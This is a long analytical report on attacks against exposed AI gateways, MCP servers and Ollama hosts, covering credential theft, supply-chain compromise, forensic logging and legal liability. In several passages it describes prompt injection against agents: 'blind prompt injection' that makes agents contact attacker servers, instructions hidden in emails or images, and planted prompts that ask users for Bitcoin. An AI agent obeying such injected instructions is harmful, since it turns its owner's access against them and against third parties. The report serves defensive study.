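ITPro opens by saying that the AI agents broke into the cloud themselves, but later agrees with SiliconANGLE that the intruder got in before using them. The evidence of what the agents could do therefore covers only the period after the intruder had a working base. The published accounts don't explain how the intruder got in, so an exposed AI service is possible, but nothing points to one. They also don't name the chatbot or say whose account it ran on. If it was a commercial service, the provider may have a record of the whole operation, which a provider would not have for UNC6508's model.

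The six hours cover planning, building and running the campaign, according to ITPro. Even 2,000 credentials in six hours is only one every eleven seconds, which an ordinary scanning script could manage. The agents saved the work of writing and repairing that script, which might have taken a person days. The owner of the cloud account therefore has much less time to notice unfamiliar machines or a jump in outgoing traffic before other organisations are affected.

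Google described the agents as autonomous, but a person obtained the access and supplied the playbooks. In the same report, Google said it had not yet seen a fully autonomous attack system used against real targets. Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, reports that about two months later Google attributed such an attack to a group using a system called exploit_agent. According to Google, such tools trade stealth for speed and leave plenty of traces on the machines they attack.

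## How gateways and tool servers lend out credentials and actions

An open gateway or MCP server lets an outsider use credentials they never see. This can give them access to far more than the models on a single Ollama server, such as paid services from several commercial providers or a company's databases and business software.

### What a gateway holds

A gateway stores the keys for all of a company's model providers in one place. According to Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure*, a LiteLLM gateway may also have permissions in the owner's cloud account and connections to internal services through MCP servers.

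The gateway also issues its own keys, which LiteLLM calls virtual keys. An administrator can give the purchasing department one key with a monthly spending limit and the legal department another. The gateway stores records of these keys in a database, so it needs a database login too.

If someone steals these credentials, shutting down the gateway doesn't make all of them useless:

| Credential | What a thief can do with it | After the owner shuts down the gateway |
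|---|---|---|
| Provider key | Call the provider directly, outside the gateway's limits and logs | Works until the owner cancels it with the provider |
| Master key | Use every model, create virtual keys and change settings | Useless, unless the owner restarts the gateway with the same key |
| Virtual key | Use the models that key allows, up to its limit | Useless, unless the owner restarts the gateway and keeps the key |
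| Database login | Copy the gateway's settings and key records | Works if the thief can reach the database |
| Cloud permissions | Use whatever the owner's cloud account allows the gateway to use | Temporary credentials work until they expire, usually within hours |

The provider keys are usually the most valuable. A spending limit on the gateway applies only to requests that pass through it, so a thief who takes the provider's key can ignore the limit.

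### Services that act for the wrong person

Security researchers call this the confused-deputy problem: a trusted service uses its own authority on behalf of someone who isn't entitled to it.

Suppose a company installs the LiteLLM gateway and never replaces the example master key from the setup guide. An outsider sends a chat request with that key. LiteLLM accepts the key and treats the request as the administrator's. It chooses a provider, attaches the company's key for that provider and forwards the request. The provider accepts the company's key, runs the model and bills the company. The outsider gets the answer without learning the provider key.

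Wiz saw the start of this on its decoys, where visitors used the example key only to ask the model for its name. The answer would tell them whether an expensive commercial model was behind the gateway.

Third parties can take actions through an MCP server in the same way. Earlier in 2026, Wiz researchers found a flaw in the part of LiteLLM that passes tool calls to MCP servers. When the check on a caller's token failed, the software continued with a blank, unrestricted user record instead of rejecting the request, so any token would work.

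If the company had connected its customer database through an MCP server, an outsider could send a meaningless token and ask for a customer's record. The gateway would pass on the request, the MCP server would log in to the database with its own password, and the outsider would receive the record. The database's log would show an ordinary query from the MCP server's account.

There is no evidence from the decoys that anyone went that far. Wiz reports that visitors exploited the flaw, but the request it published was for a list of models, not for a tool. The same request would also reveal a gateway with no master key, because older versions of LiteLLM accepted any value in that case. Some of these visitors may have been looking for such a gateway rather than the flaw.

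Both examples begin with a failed login check, but a service can also act for the wrong person when its login works. If an MCP server uses one powerful database account for all staff, an employee who should see only contracts might be able to get payroll records through it. An agent that reads a supplier's email might follow instructions hidden in the text (prompt injection), using the access of the employee it works for.

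### Three break-ins that Microsoft investigated

In August 2026 Microsoft described intrusions into three kinds of AI service: a LiteLLM gateway, a RAGFlow installation and a Kestra installation. RAGFlow lets models answer questions about an organisation's documents, and Kestra runs automated workflows.

Microsoft has high confidence that the LiteLLM intruder probably got in through the exposed gateway. It says the evidence is consistent with the intruder combining two known flaws. One let a logged-in user run commands through a function for testing MCP servers. The other, in the web framework that LiteLLM is built on, could let a caller skip the login.

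The intruder's commands ran inside the gateway's process. They copied its environment variables, including the provider keys, the master key and the database login, and then installed disguised mining software. A script also deleted scheduled tasks belonging to rival miners. The intruder used the stolen login to copy tables of model settings and virtual keys from the company's database on Azure, and added an SSH key to one of the machine's service accounts so they could log in remotely again.

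In the RAGFlow case, Microsoft again has high confidence that the exposed application was the likely way in, but low confidence about which flaw the intruder used, if any. The server first fetched a web address that the intruder had supplied, and several days later the intruder ran code in the same service. Several published flaws could have allowed this, but the relevant code all runs in one process, so Microsoft couldn't distinguish between them through its monitoring.

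The RAGFlow intruder altered the application's startup code so that whenever a user entered a provider's key, RAGFlow sent the intruder a copy. If the copying failed, the added code hid the error and the application kept running normally. This method captured only keys entered after the change. An owner who suspected a theft and replaced the keys without finding the altered code would have sent the intruder the new ones.

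Microsoft is inconsistent about Kestra. In its main account, it states with high confidence that the intruder probably used a particular flaw to bypass the login, but in its summary table it says only that the exposed service was probably the way in and that the flaw provides "relevant public vulnerability context".

Once inside Kestra, the intruder created a workflow that ran shell commands. Kestra is designed to run tasks, so the intruder needed no further flaw to do this. The Kestra container also had access to Docker's control socket, a connection through which a program can inspect the other containers on the same host. The intruder used it to read those containers' environment variables, where developers often put passwords. The applications in those containers could have lost their credentials even if they had no flaws and no public ports. The intruder also installed a miner and later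 saved collected data in Kestra's storage.

Microsoft concludes that the intruders in all three cases wanted to steal credentials, keep access and make money from the victim's computing power. The RAGFlow case doesn't fully support that conclusion, because Microsoft found no miner there. The company also lists one internet address as scanning infrastructure for several AI targets, so the same group may have been involved in more than one case. Microsoft doesn't report whether anyone used the stolen provider keys.

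### What attackers did on Wiz's decoys

Wiz ran its decoys for 90 days. They imitated LiteLLM, Ollama, the database ChromaDB and several tools for building AI applications, including Flowise, LangChain and Langflow. The company doesn't say how many attacks it recorded, so its study is evidence of what attackers do but not of how often they do it.

Attackers on the LiteLLM decoys used the MCP testing function that Microsoft describes. An administrator who wants to add an MCP server can enter the command that starts it, and LiteLLM runs the command to see whether the server responds. The attackers entered a script that installed a miner and then responded as a real MCP server would, so the test appeared to succeed. The script deleted the installation files while the miner kept running, so the owner would find little on the disk.

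In June 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added this flaw to its list of flaws that attackers are known to use. Wiz notes that outside researchers have linked the ransomware group Qilin to attacks that combine this flaw with the login bypass. Any other product that tests a configuration by running whatever command the configuration contains could have a similar weakness.

Some attackers, or whoever wrote their tools, knew LiteLLM well. The attackers read its master key from the running program's memory, which an ordinary password-stealing tool might not search. On a Langflow decoy, an attacker hid a miner in a folder with the same name as Claude Code's settings folder, which an administrator of an AI server would probably expect to see.

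Wiz also describes "blind prompt injection", in which an attacker tells an agent to run a command that contacts a server the attacker controls. The attacker can't see the command's output, but contact with the server shows that the agent ran it. According to Wiz, attackers used this technique on LangChain, Flowise, Open WebUI and the workflow builder Node-RED, and successful sessions ended with the attacker deploying a miner.

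The evidence for this is weaker than for the attacks on LiteLLM, because Wiz doesn't have the attackers' prompts. It reconstructed the prompt it publishes from the processes that ran and from known techniques. Node-RED also lets anyone who can edit a workflow add a step that runs commands directly. The miner Wiz describes was in a Node-RED folder, so that attacker may not have needed to prompt a model at all.

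### A hijacked gateway with access to Amazon Bedrock

Darktrace's *When AI infrastructure becomes part of the attack surface* describes a real company's gateway, a rented Amazon server named "LiteLLM-Proxy" that was mining cryptocurrency on 12 June 2026. The server had permission to use Amazon Bedrock, which offers models from several companies. An intruder who could run commands on it could probably have used its temporary cloud credentials to run those models at the owner's expense, without finding a provider key.

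The server's remote-login port was open to the internet, and Darktrace saw many short connections to it that looked like password guessing. The server then downloaded a 3.42-megabyte file from an address that appeared to host mining software. A few minutes later it began contacting a mining pool, a service that divides mining work among many machines. Darktrace had no logs from the server and couldn't confirm that any login had succeeded. It found no evidence that the intruder had used a published flaw in LiteLLM.

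Wiz's study makes such a flaw more plausible. Attackers used the MCP testing function to download a miner onto Wiz's LiteLLM decoys from the same address that supplied the miner in Darktrace's case. Neither company mentions the match. It doesn't prove how the intruder got in, because criminals can use one download server for several kinds of attack, and Darktrace doesn't say whether LiteLLM's own interface was reachable from the internet. But it is a reason not to assume that the intruder guessed a password.

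On 13 June, someone using an IP address in Vietnam tried to use a different account belonging to the same customer to list and run Bedrock models, check the account's email-sending quota and create a new user. The attempts to use Bedrock failed. Darktrace couldn't establish a link between the two incidents. An intruder who controlled the gateway would probably not have needed another account to reach Bedrock, which is weak evidence against a link.

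Sean Malone, chief information security officer at the identity security company BeyondTrust, sees little new in the break-in. In SiliconANGLE's *Darktrace finds AI gateway with Amazon Bedrock access hijacked for cryptomining* (2026), he compares it with cloud intrusions going back to at least 2018 and says the gateway matters only because of how much an intruder can reach from it. This seems right. The miner's operator apparently treated the gateway as an ordinary computer, even though access to Bedrock may have been worth far more than the processor time. Some visitors to Wiz's decoys were more careful and checked which models were available.

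### When the software arrives already altered

An owner can also lose a gateway's credentials without exposing anything to the internet. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two altered versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, the public site from which Python programmers install software. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the versions were available for about 40 minutes before PyPI blocked them. The altered versions searched the machine they were installed on for cloud credentials, SSH keys, database passwords and other secrets, and sent what they found to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own.

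The attackers seem to have got in through Trivy, a scanner that LiteLLM used to check its own software for weaknesses, according to *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026). Dholakia and Jaff, who run LiteLLM, describe three mistakes. The company hadn't specified which version of Trivy its automated build system should use, so the system ran an altered one. Every step of the build shared one environment. That environment also contained long-lived credentials for publishing new releases, which the altered scanner could read.

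The attackers could use those credentials to upload their own versions of LiteLLM directly to PyPI. They didn't change its public source code, so a customer who inspected that code would have found nothing wrong.

The company FutureSearch was the first to report the altered release to PyPI. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) describes how the owner's account closed a public GitHub discussion of the problem as "not planned" and hundreds of bots filled it with spam. FutureSearch concluded that the attackers had very likely taken over the LiteLLM author's accounts.

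The altered versions could have reached anyone who installed LiteLLM that day without specifying a version, including people who installed it only as a dependency of an agent or another product. Customers who used the official container image were safe because it specifies exact versions of its components. LiteLLM tells anyone who installed the package before 16:00 UTC to check their systems. PyPI had blocked the altered versions more than four hours earlier and had deleted the files by 16:00, so the later cutoff may be a precaution.

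This is a supply-chain attack in the usual sense. The owner installs the altered software, which then sends the credentials out, so neither a firewall that blocks incoming connections nor a strong master key stops it.

Investigators blame the attack on TeamPCP, a criminal group that altered many widely used developer tools. *Two Alleged 'TeamPCP' Hackers Arrested in Australia* (Krebs, 2026) cites a description of the group's method as a cycle in which malware in one tool steals credentials from the developers who use it, and the group uses some of those credentials to publish an altered version of another tool. The step from Trivy to LiteLLM fits this pattern.

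The FBI's 2 July alert, *Cyber Criminal Group TeamPCP* (2026), warned that the group was collecting cloud access tokens and SSH keys in this way. WaterISAC's notice for water utilities, *FBI Warns of TeamPCP Software Supply Chain Compromises*, repeats the FBI's point that attackers may still be able to use stolen credentials long after the original compromise. Removing the altered package doesn't cancel keys it has already sent out.

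On 26 August 2026, police searched properties in the Perth area of Western Australia and arrested two men, aged 21 and 23. *Australia charges two men for TeamPCP supply-chain hacking spree* (Martin, 2026) reports that they face 14 charges between them. The charges have yet to be proved. At a press conference the next day, recorded in the Australian Federal Police's *AFP, FBI, and WAPF Joint Announcement* (2026), the Australian commander said these were the first arrests in the investigation. An FBI representative called one of the men TeamPCP's alleged leader, but the commander would say only that both were alleged members.

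The police estimate that TeamPCP's malicious code potentially compromised more than 1,000 organisations and led to the theft of more than 500,000 credentials. These figures cover the whole campaign, and the police give no separate figure for LiteLLM. The commander left out the word "potentially" when answering questions.

CloudSEK's *FBI FLASH-20260702-01 Explained* (2026) gives higher figures of more than 2,500 organisations and about 434,000 automated build systems. But it counts possible exposure and warns that the malicious code may not have run in all of them. The FBI representative couldn't rule out that copies of the altered software still exist.

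### What the 48% figure measures

SentinelLABS and Censys found that 48% of exposed Ollama hosts advertise tool calling. They asked hosts for their capability labels and counted the hosts whose labels included "tools". They don't report testing whether any of the hosts could run code.

On 38% of hosts, the labels were "completion" and "tools", which SentinelLABS interprets as the ability to generate text and execute functions. The remaining ten percentage points presumably came from hosts with additional labels, such as one for understanding images.

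The label almost certainly describes the model, not any tools connected to the host. The study also found "vision" on 22% of hosts and "thinking" on 26%, and both are model abilities. Ollama's weather example supports the same reading, since the client supplies the function and runs it.

A host would therefore advertise tool calling if its owner downloaded a suitable Qwen model, even if the model was connected to nothing. A stranger could also make someone else's open server advertise tool calling by downloading such a model onto it.

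So the 48% figure doesn't show that these hosts can run code. It also isn't an upper limit on the number that can, because some agents use models without the label by picking commands out of ordinary text.

Even if the owner runs an agent that uses the server, the agent never receives the reply to a stranger's prompt. The stranger could use the owner's tools only by reaching the agent itself, altering the model it relies on, or getting instructions into something the agent reads.

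SentinelLABS's warning that outsiders could query internal documents has a similar problem. The researchers describe an outsider asking an exposed system to summarise a project roadmap or list the keys in a company's code. They took the presence of both a chat model and an embedding model, which converts text into numbers so that software can search it by meaning, as a sign that a host was used for document search. The warning applies if the application that holds the documents is open, but a stranger who sends a question straight to Ollama bypasses that application, so the model has no documents to answer from.

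### Exposed MCP servers

A stranger who reaches an exposed MCP server might be able to act through it, because the server carries out actions itself, often with its own credentials. SiliconANGLE's *Wiz finds AI has moved from tool to infrastructure* (2026) reports that Wiz found MCP servers in at least 80% of the cloud environments it studied in 2025, and that 5% of environments had at least one exposed to the internet. If both figures are about right, roughly one in 16 of the environments with an MCP server exposed one.

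SentinelLABS's 48% is a share of Ollama hosts that were already exposed, whereas Wiz's 5% is a share of whole cloud environments, most of which had no exposed MCP server. The lower percentage may still reflect the more serious problem.

Wiz's figure doesn't show how many of the exposed MCP servers would accept a stranger's request, but many probably required a login. SiliconANGLE says the study covered hundreds of thousands of environments. Even if it covered only 200,000, Wiz's figure would mean that 10,000 had an exposed server. In May 2026, Censys found MCP servers accepting connections without credentials at only 8,758 addresses, although it may have missed some.

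The harm also depends on what each server can do. An open MCP server that looks up the weather gives a stranger almost nothing, but one that can edit customer records could let the stranger change them using the company's login.

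## Why the activity is hard to trace

When a stranger uses an open model server, an investigator may want to know who owns the machine and who directed the work, and these questions require different evidence. A company's name in a registration record doesn't show that its staff sent the requests. An investigator who has only an outsider's alias still doesn't know whom to warn about the open port.

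### Who owns the machine

An investigator usually starts with an IP address. Five regional registries, such as RIPE NCC in Europe and ARIN in North America, hand out blocks of addresses and publish which organisation holds each block. Each record lists the organisation's name and country, and usually an abuse contact, a mailbox for complaints about traffic from those addresses.

The organisation named in an IP address's registration record often doesn't own the machine using that address. A university or a large company may hold its own block of addresses, and the record then names it. For a rented server, the record usually names the hosting company, and for a home connection, the internet provider. Only the provider's customer records connect the address to a customer, and providers normally show those only to police or a court. An investigator also needs the exact time of the connection,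 because a home customer's address can change from week to week. Some providers put many customers behind one address at once, so the investigator may also need the port number the connection came from.

A provider's abuse contact can forward a warning to the owner even if the sender doesn't know who the owner is. Some providers don't forward these warnings. Cohen and Fogel write that the company hosting the reseller they investigated had thousands of abuse reports against it, and that the reseller was still operating when they published.

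The machine itself may reveal more about who runs it than the registry does. Its security certificate may contain a company's domain name, and a chat interface may show a logo on its sign-in page. A bare Ollama server has neither, though the name of a privately trained model can be a clue.

SentinelLABS reports that 16% of the hosts in its study had no infrastructure tier, such as "hyperscaler" or "telecom/residential", and that 19% had no network type. These figures don't support its conclusion that nearly one-fifth of the infrastructure is "anonymous", because a missing label means that the network wasn't classified, not that its owner is unknown. Each network still has a registered holder, and SentinelLABS counted 4,032 separate networks in its data. An unlabelled host could belong to a firm whose name and telephone number are in the registry.

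A label doesn't identify a host's owner. The 56% of hosts on fixed-line telecom networks all have labels, but for most of them a registration record would name only the telecom company. Outside investigators therefore probably can't identify the owner for a share of machines far larger than a fifth. SentinelLABS is right that security teams can often see an open server without knowing whose it is, but the share of hosts without labels doesn't measure how often this happens.

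### What the servers log by default

An investigator trying to find out who directed the work relies first on what the owner's software recorded. By default, none of the three most relevant products keeps the text of requests.

| Software | What it logs by default | Text of prompts | Whom the log names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ollama | Model loading, and the time, path and source address of each request | No, though debug logging may add it | Nobody |
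| vLLM | The path and source address of each request | No, and the owner must change two settings to get it | Nobody |
| LiteLLM | Model, tokens, cost, client software and a fingerprint of the caller's key | No, until an administrator turns it on | The user and team registered for the key |

Murtuza (2026) installed Ollama on clean Windows and Linux machines, ran ten prompts containing unique keywords and then searched the disks (*Forensic Implications of Localized AI*). A history file contained every prompt typed into Ollama's command-line program, but not the model's answers. It did not contain prompts sent through Ollama's network interface, which is how an outsider's prompts would arrive.

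Murtuza considers a suspect who runs a model on their own computer, and treats the files that list a server's models as proof of what the user downloaded. On an exposed server, a visitor may have added some of those models, so the same evidence can point to the wrong person.

Finding Ollama's log also takes some care, because its location depends on the setup. According to Ollama's *Troubleshooting* page, the log goes to the system journal on Linux systems that use systemd, as most do, and to the container's own output when Ollama runs in a container. Murtuza gives one location for every system, a file in the user's home folder. An owner who replaces a suspicious container with a clean one will normally delete the old container's log as well. If a proxy sits in front of the server, the log may show only the proxy's address. The company behind Ollama can't supply the missing records, because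 it doesn't see prompts that run locally.

Even so, owners can see slightly more than the "elevated compute and an open port" that Clark describes. After the sessions that Sysdig recorded, Ollama's log would also have contained hundreds of requests from unfamiliar addresses, but no evidence that they came from an attack tool.

An exposed LM Studio server would leave much better evidence. According to Murtuza, LM Studio keeps monthly logs that include the addresses of other machines that connect to it, and separately stores every request it runs, including those from scripts.

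How much vLLM records depends on its version. Request logging is now off by default, but it was on by default in the older version described in Red Hat's *vLLM server arguments*. Turning on request logging is also no longer enough to record prompts. In *Vllm 0.16.0 version log changes*, a thread on vLLM's forum, a user who had turned on several kinds of logging, including the most detailed level, could see the model's output but not the input. An automated assistant replied that since version 0.11.2 vLLM has logged prompts only at that level.

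vLLM's access log, which holds the source addresses, is on by default. But Red Hat's *Chapter 5. vLLM arguments reference* suggests switching it off in production to make the server respond faster. An owner who takes that advice could be left with no record of who connected, unless a proxy or firewall keeps one.

LiteLLM keeps the most information because its customers want to know which department spent what. According to LiteLLM's *Spend Tracking*, each record includes the key's user and team and a hash of the key (a code that nobody can turn back into the key). It can also include an end user's name, but the caller supplies that name and LiteLLM doesn't check it. If there is no key, LiteLLM's usage reports list the spending under "unattributed". LiteLLM's *StandardLoggingPayload Specification*, which describes the format for passing records to other logging tools, lists the caller's address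 as an optional field.

LiteLLM's *Getting Started with UI Logs* explains that an administrator can have the gateway store the text of requests and replies. LiteLLM's *UI Spend Log Settings* warns that turning this setting on does not add text to earlier records. An administrator can also turn the records off, or have LiteLLM delete them after a period such as seven days. If a company with a seven-day limit learns of the misuse from its monthly bill, most of the evidence will already be gone. An outsider with the master key has an administrator's powers and could presumably shorten the limit.

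### What a source address shows

A source IP address identifies the last machine to send the request, which may be the outsider's own computer, a rented server, a commercial VPN or another victim's machine. A home IP address doesn't prove that the person who lives there was involved, because criminals also rent out access to hijacked home connections.

Counting IP addresses doesn't establish how many people are involved. For *OllamaDrama*, Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis (2026) ran four Ollama decoys for 84 days in the summer of 2026, two in a commercial cloud and two on a university network. They recorded requests from 2,793 addresses. About 65% of the addresses contacted only one decoy, and 8% contacted all four. The researchers suggest that either a few operators do most of the wide scanning or operators spread it across separate pools of addresses.

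Only 1,072 of the addresses requested the server's front page, where a visitor would normally check that Ollama is running. The researchers say possible reasons include that outsiders rely on search engines such as Shodan for this check, or use different addresses at different stages. If outsiders switch addresses, an owner who finds the address that used the model could miss the one that discovered it.

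Elzer and colleagues grouped requests into one session if they shared an address and client name, with no gap longer than 30 minutes. By that rule, two people behind one office router could count as a single visitor. The operator Sysdig watched used four addresses and would count as at least four visitors.

### What keys and request text add

A valid key shows which credential the caller used, but the caller may have stolen it. Mandiant found that in 83% of the cloud incidents it handled in the second half of 2025, intruders got in by exploiting an identity problem, such as by using stolen credentials or tricking an employee. In such cases, the log may contain the name of a real employee who didn't make the requests.

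A stolen key may also have several users. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* (2026) describes malicious code that stole a GitHub token from a company's developer and immediately posted it in a public repository. An unknown group used the token later that day. Two days after the theft, a group that Google tracks as UNC6426 was exploring the company's GitHub account. Anyone who found the repository could also have used the token, and GitHub's records would have shown the developer's account each time.

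Example keys are worse as evidence, because everyone who reads the setup guide has the same one.

The text of a request can reveal much more, because it carries an agent's instructions and recent history. In the Codex case that Zenity Labs recorded, the requests included Windows folder paths and an instruction to answer only in Chinese. Both were weak clues, because the Windows account was called "Administrator" and people in many countries write Chinese. Elzer and colleagues saw prompts in at least eight languages.

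Outsiders also control what they write, so they can leave false clues. Shared text from a public tool, such as the standard instructions for the penetration-testing agent Strix, doesn't show that two sessions came from the same user.

Most owners don't keep this text, though decoys do. An owner may be able to recover some of it from the server's memory, which Murtuza recommends copying while the software is still running. A worried owner would probably start by restarting the server, which destroys that evidence.

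### Host records and payments

If an outsider only sent prompts, the host holds little evidence beyond the server's log. If they ran commands, they may have left files, login records or scheduled tasks. Google Cloud writes that sophisticated state-sponsored groups and nearly all major ransomware gangs now tamper with such evidence by deleting logs, saved copies of memory and disk snapshots. Data in a container can disappear within seconds even if no one deliberately deletes it.

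A cloud provider keeps a separate record of administrative actions, such as creating a machine or a user account. Google, which sells such logging, calls its own version tamper-resistant. An intruder on one machine would have trouble changing this record. But the record shows only which account acted, so actions taken with a stolen key appear under the account the key belongs to.

Payments can lead to a person because banks and payment companies normally check their customers' identities. Someone who uses another person's exposed model for their own use pays nobody, so there is no payment to follow. When an outsider uses an exposed gateway, the gateway's owner gets the bill, so the payment records lead to the owner.

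Outsiders who want money have to provide a way to pay them. Elzer and colleagues recorded 27 requests intended to plant instructions in a model to make it ask its users for a Bitcoin donation. The example they publish is signed "deadbugz". Bitcoin payments are public, so anyone can see whether the donation wallet received money and where it went next. If the owner exchanged it for ordinary currency, the exchange may have a record of their name.

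### A request that passes through a reseller

Suppose a buyer pays a reseller for cheap access to a commercial model. The reseller's software sends the buyer's request to a company's LiteLLM gateway, which still accepts the example master key. The gateway attaches the company's own key and forwards the request to the model provider.

No published case documents a whole chain like this one. But investigators have described resellers that pool other people's credentials, and decoys have recorded visitors trying the example key.

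| Party | Source address | Key or account | Payment | Text of the request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reseller | The buyer's, or that of a relay the buyer uses | The buyer's account with the reseller | The buyer's PayPal or cryptocurrency payment | Sees it and can keep it |
| Gateway's owner | The reseller's server | The master key | Only a higher bill from the provider | Passes it on but doesn't store it by default |
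| Model provider | The company's gateway | The company's provider key | The company's payment details | Sees it and may keep it for a time |

An investigator who starts at the model provider can easily trace a request to the company, because the provider key belongs to it. If the company logged source addresses, the investigator can then trace the request to the reseller's server, but no further, because only the reseller can match it to a buyer.

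The reseller may well have the necessary records. A reseller that charges by use has to track how much each customer used. If police seized those records, they could compare the times, models and token counts with the gateway's log. A reseller that charges a flat monthly fee has less reason to keep such details. Even with these records, a buyer who paid in cryptocurrency under a false name might be hard to find.

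If the company kept no log of requests to its gateway, the activity can be traced only as far as that gateway. The provider's records list only requests sent from the gateway with the company's key, and the company has no evidence that someone else made them.

The text of a request can get past both breaks in the trail. If the buyer's coding agent includes a project name or folder path, that text normally reaches the provider unchanged, even though the reseller's server has hidden the buyer's address. Request headers, the technical information sent ahead of the text, are less likely to survive because each relay can replace or drop them.

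### Whose address the target sees

If the buyer uses the model to run an attack tool, the target sees only the address of the machine running the tool, or of a relay in front of it, as with any borrowed model. The reseller, the company and the model provider don't appear in the target's logs.

The owner's address appears only if one of the owner's systems makes the connection. An outsider who can run commands on the host can cause this, as in the second ShadowRay campaign, whose operators used hijacked clusters to attack others. An outsider without command-line access can also cause it through an exposed workflow builder or MCP server, if one of its tools fetches web pages or sends messages.

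A model server can also make a few connections of its own. Elzer and colleagues recorded 17 requests for their decoys to download a model from an outside web address and 14 to upload one. Most of these addresses belonged to a testing service that logs incoming connections, so the senders were apparently checking whether they could make the server connect to an outside address. A real Ollama server that carried out such a request would have contacted the service from its owner's IP address. But downloading and uploading models are management functions. When the server generates text with a model on its own machine, it communicates only with the caller. With a cloud model, it also contacts Ollama's cloud.

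SentinelLABS warns of "identity laundering", in which attackers hide behind home connections because websites tend to trust traffic from them. In its example, an image-reading model on a home machine processes an image containing an attacker's hidden instructions. If the model can also call tools, SentinelLABS argues, this could produce malicious traffic that seems to come from an ordinary household.

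For that to happen, the machine must also run software that carries out the model's tool calls, since a plain Ollama server would only return the call to whoever sent the image. An attacker who can reach an open server also doesn't need an image, because they can type the instructions directly. Hiding them in an image makes sense if the owner's agent will open it, for example as an email attachment, but that attack would work even if the model server were closed to the internet.

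Identity laundering is therefore a risk on home machines where outsiders can run commands or tools. SentinelLABS doesn't report finding any machine used this way, and its capability labels aren't enough to determine how many could be.

The term fits gateways better because, in the reseller example, the provider sees the company's key and address, so the buyer works under the company's identity. The same is presumably true of a stranger's request through an Ollama server signed in to Ollama's cloud. In both cases, the borrowed identity hides the outsider from the model provider but not from a target.

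### How far investigators have got

Tracing can link sessions to each other, connect them to an account or alias, or identify a person. Three investigations of exposed AI servers partly traced the activity.

Sysdig linked four sessions, which Clark attributes to one operator because they used the same tool against the same private practice targets, from home internet connections in India. The tool is the strongest evidence, since its detailed instructions don't seem to be public. Clark says the addresses changed because home connections ordinarily get new ones over time. That could explain the three addresses from one provider in Hyderabad, but not the fourth, which belonged to a second provider. The operator may have used a phone's connection, worked from another building or shared the tool with a colleague. The sessions almost certainly involve one tool, and probably one person or a small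 team.

Clark advises defenders to rely more on the tool's distinctive text than on the addresses, which often change between operations. But if the tool's author published it, as the makers of Strix did, matching text would no longer indicate that sessions came from the same user.

Google's labels for intruders are similar. A label such as UNC6508 ("UNC" stands for "uncategorised") covers activity that analysts think belongs together, whether or not they know who is behind it.

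The Codex operator's software sent a header containing a GitHub username and the name of a repository, a web-design project that the operator apparently had open at the time. Zenity Labs traced these to an anonymous GitHub user with several repositories and concluded that this user was probably the operator.

Because anyone can fake a header, the researchers also ran Codex against their own servers and compared its requests with the ones they had captured. The matching structure is good evidence that the client was Codex, but it doesn't confirm the username. Developers often work on copies of other people's projects, so the account could belong to the project's owner rather than the person running Codex. Zenity Labs' use of "likely" therefore seems about right.

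The same post says its three cases appear to involve distinct operators. They used different addresses and tools, but all three were active within two days of each other, and Sysdig's case shows that different addresses don't prove different operators.

Pillar named an alias, "Hecker", which appeared on the reseller's administration page in the greeting "Hiii I'm Hecker". Cohen and Fogel connect that name to two others, Sakuya and LiveGamer101. The shop shares its nameservers and email settings with another online service, which people had publicly accused of attacking its competitors. The nameservers belong to Cloudflare, which assigns the same ones to many unrelated customers, so they are weak evidence of a link on their own. The shared email security record would be stronger evidence if both services used it to send reports to the same private mailbox, but the post doesn't include the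 record's contents.

The title of the post calls this the "first attributed" campaign of its kind, but the attribution is only to an alias.

None of the three investigations identified a person. To do that, investigators would need the Indian internet providers' customer records, the email and login history GitHub holds for the account, or the details PayPal holds for the reseller's account. Police can often compel companies to hand over such records, which security companies can't do. Australian police have gone further than any of these investigations by arresting two alleged members of TeamPCP, though a court has yet to decide whether they are the right people.

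## Who is responsible for an exposed server

Five parties contribute to the misuse of an exposed server: the outsider who uses it, the owner who left it open, the company that wrote the software, the provider that hosts or connects the machine, and the developer of the model. The law is strictest with the outsider, whom investigators often can't identify, and much less strict with hosting providers and model developers.

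### The outsider

British law is clearer on whether using a server that has no password is a crime. Section 1 of the *Computer Misuse Act 1990* makes it an offence to cause a computer to perform any function in order to gain access to a program or data, if the access is unauthorised and the person knows it. The section doesn't mention passwords. According to the law firm JD Spicer's guide, *Computer Misuse Act 1990*, access is unauthorised when the person has neither the right to control that access nor consent from someone who does.

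An owner who opens a port for a colleague hasn't consented to a stranger using it, but the prosecution would still have to prove that the stranger knew this. A stranger who found the server in a directory of "free" models, like the ones that listed the SANS decoy, could say they thought the owner had offered it to the public.

The maximum sentence is two years in prison. It rises to five if the person intended to commit a further serious offence, such as fraud, and to ten for deliberately or recklessly impairing a computer or its data, which would probably cover deleting the owner's models. The Act also makes it a crime to supply data in the belief that someone is likely to use it for such offences, so a broker who sells lists of open servers could be liable. The basic offence applies if either the outsider or the computer was in the UK.

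In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer "without authorization" and obtain information from it. In 2021 the Supreme Court compared authorisation to a gate that is either up or down. Zhao (2023) objects in *Gates of Computer Trespass* that the Court never defined the gates, and proposes counting both restrictions in a system's code and checks on the user's identity as gates.

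An outsider's lawyer would probably rely on the Ninth Circuit's *hiQ Labs, Inc. v. LinkedIn Corp.* (2022), which concerned a company that copied public LinkedIn profiles. The court distinguished computers open to the general public from those that require permission, and thought that "without authorization" didn't fit the first kind. In a passage quoted by the National Law Review, it wrote that a computer hosting a public website "has erected no gates to lift or lower in the first place." An Ollama server that accepts requests from anyone also has no gate, at least in the technical sense.

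But LinkedIn's members had chosen to make their profiles public, whereas many owners of open model servers don't know that strangers can reach them. The court was also ruling on a preliminary injunction, so it decided only that the company had raised a serious question.

An outsider who uses someone else's key is in a much weaker position. Paige Thompson, a former Seattle technology worker, scanned Amazon's cloud for badly configured accounts, copied data from more than 30 organisations and used some of the access to mine cryptocurrency. Thompson argued that the scanner had merely found misconfigured systems and used the credentials they made available. Nixon Peabody (2022) reports that the judge compared this to claiming that an intruder must have had permission because they found a key and didn't have to smash a window. The judge didn't need to decide whether finding the misconfigured servers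 was an offence. A jury found Thompson guilty in June 2022 of wire fraud, unauthorised access and damaging a protected computer (U.S. Attorney's Office, *Former hacker sentenced for stealing computer power to mine cryptocurrency*).

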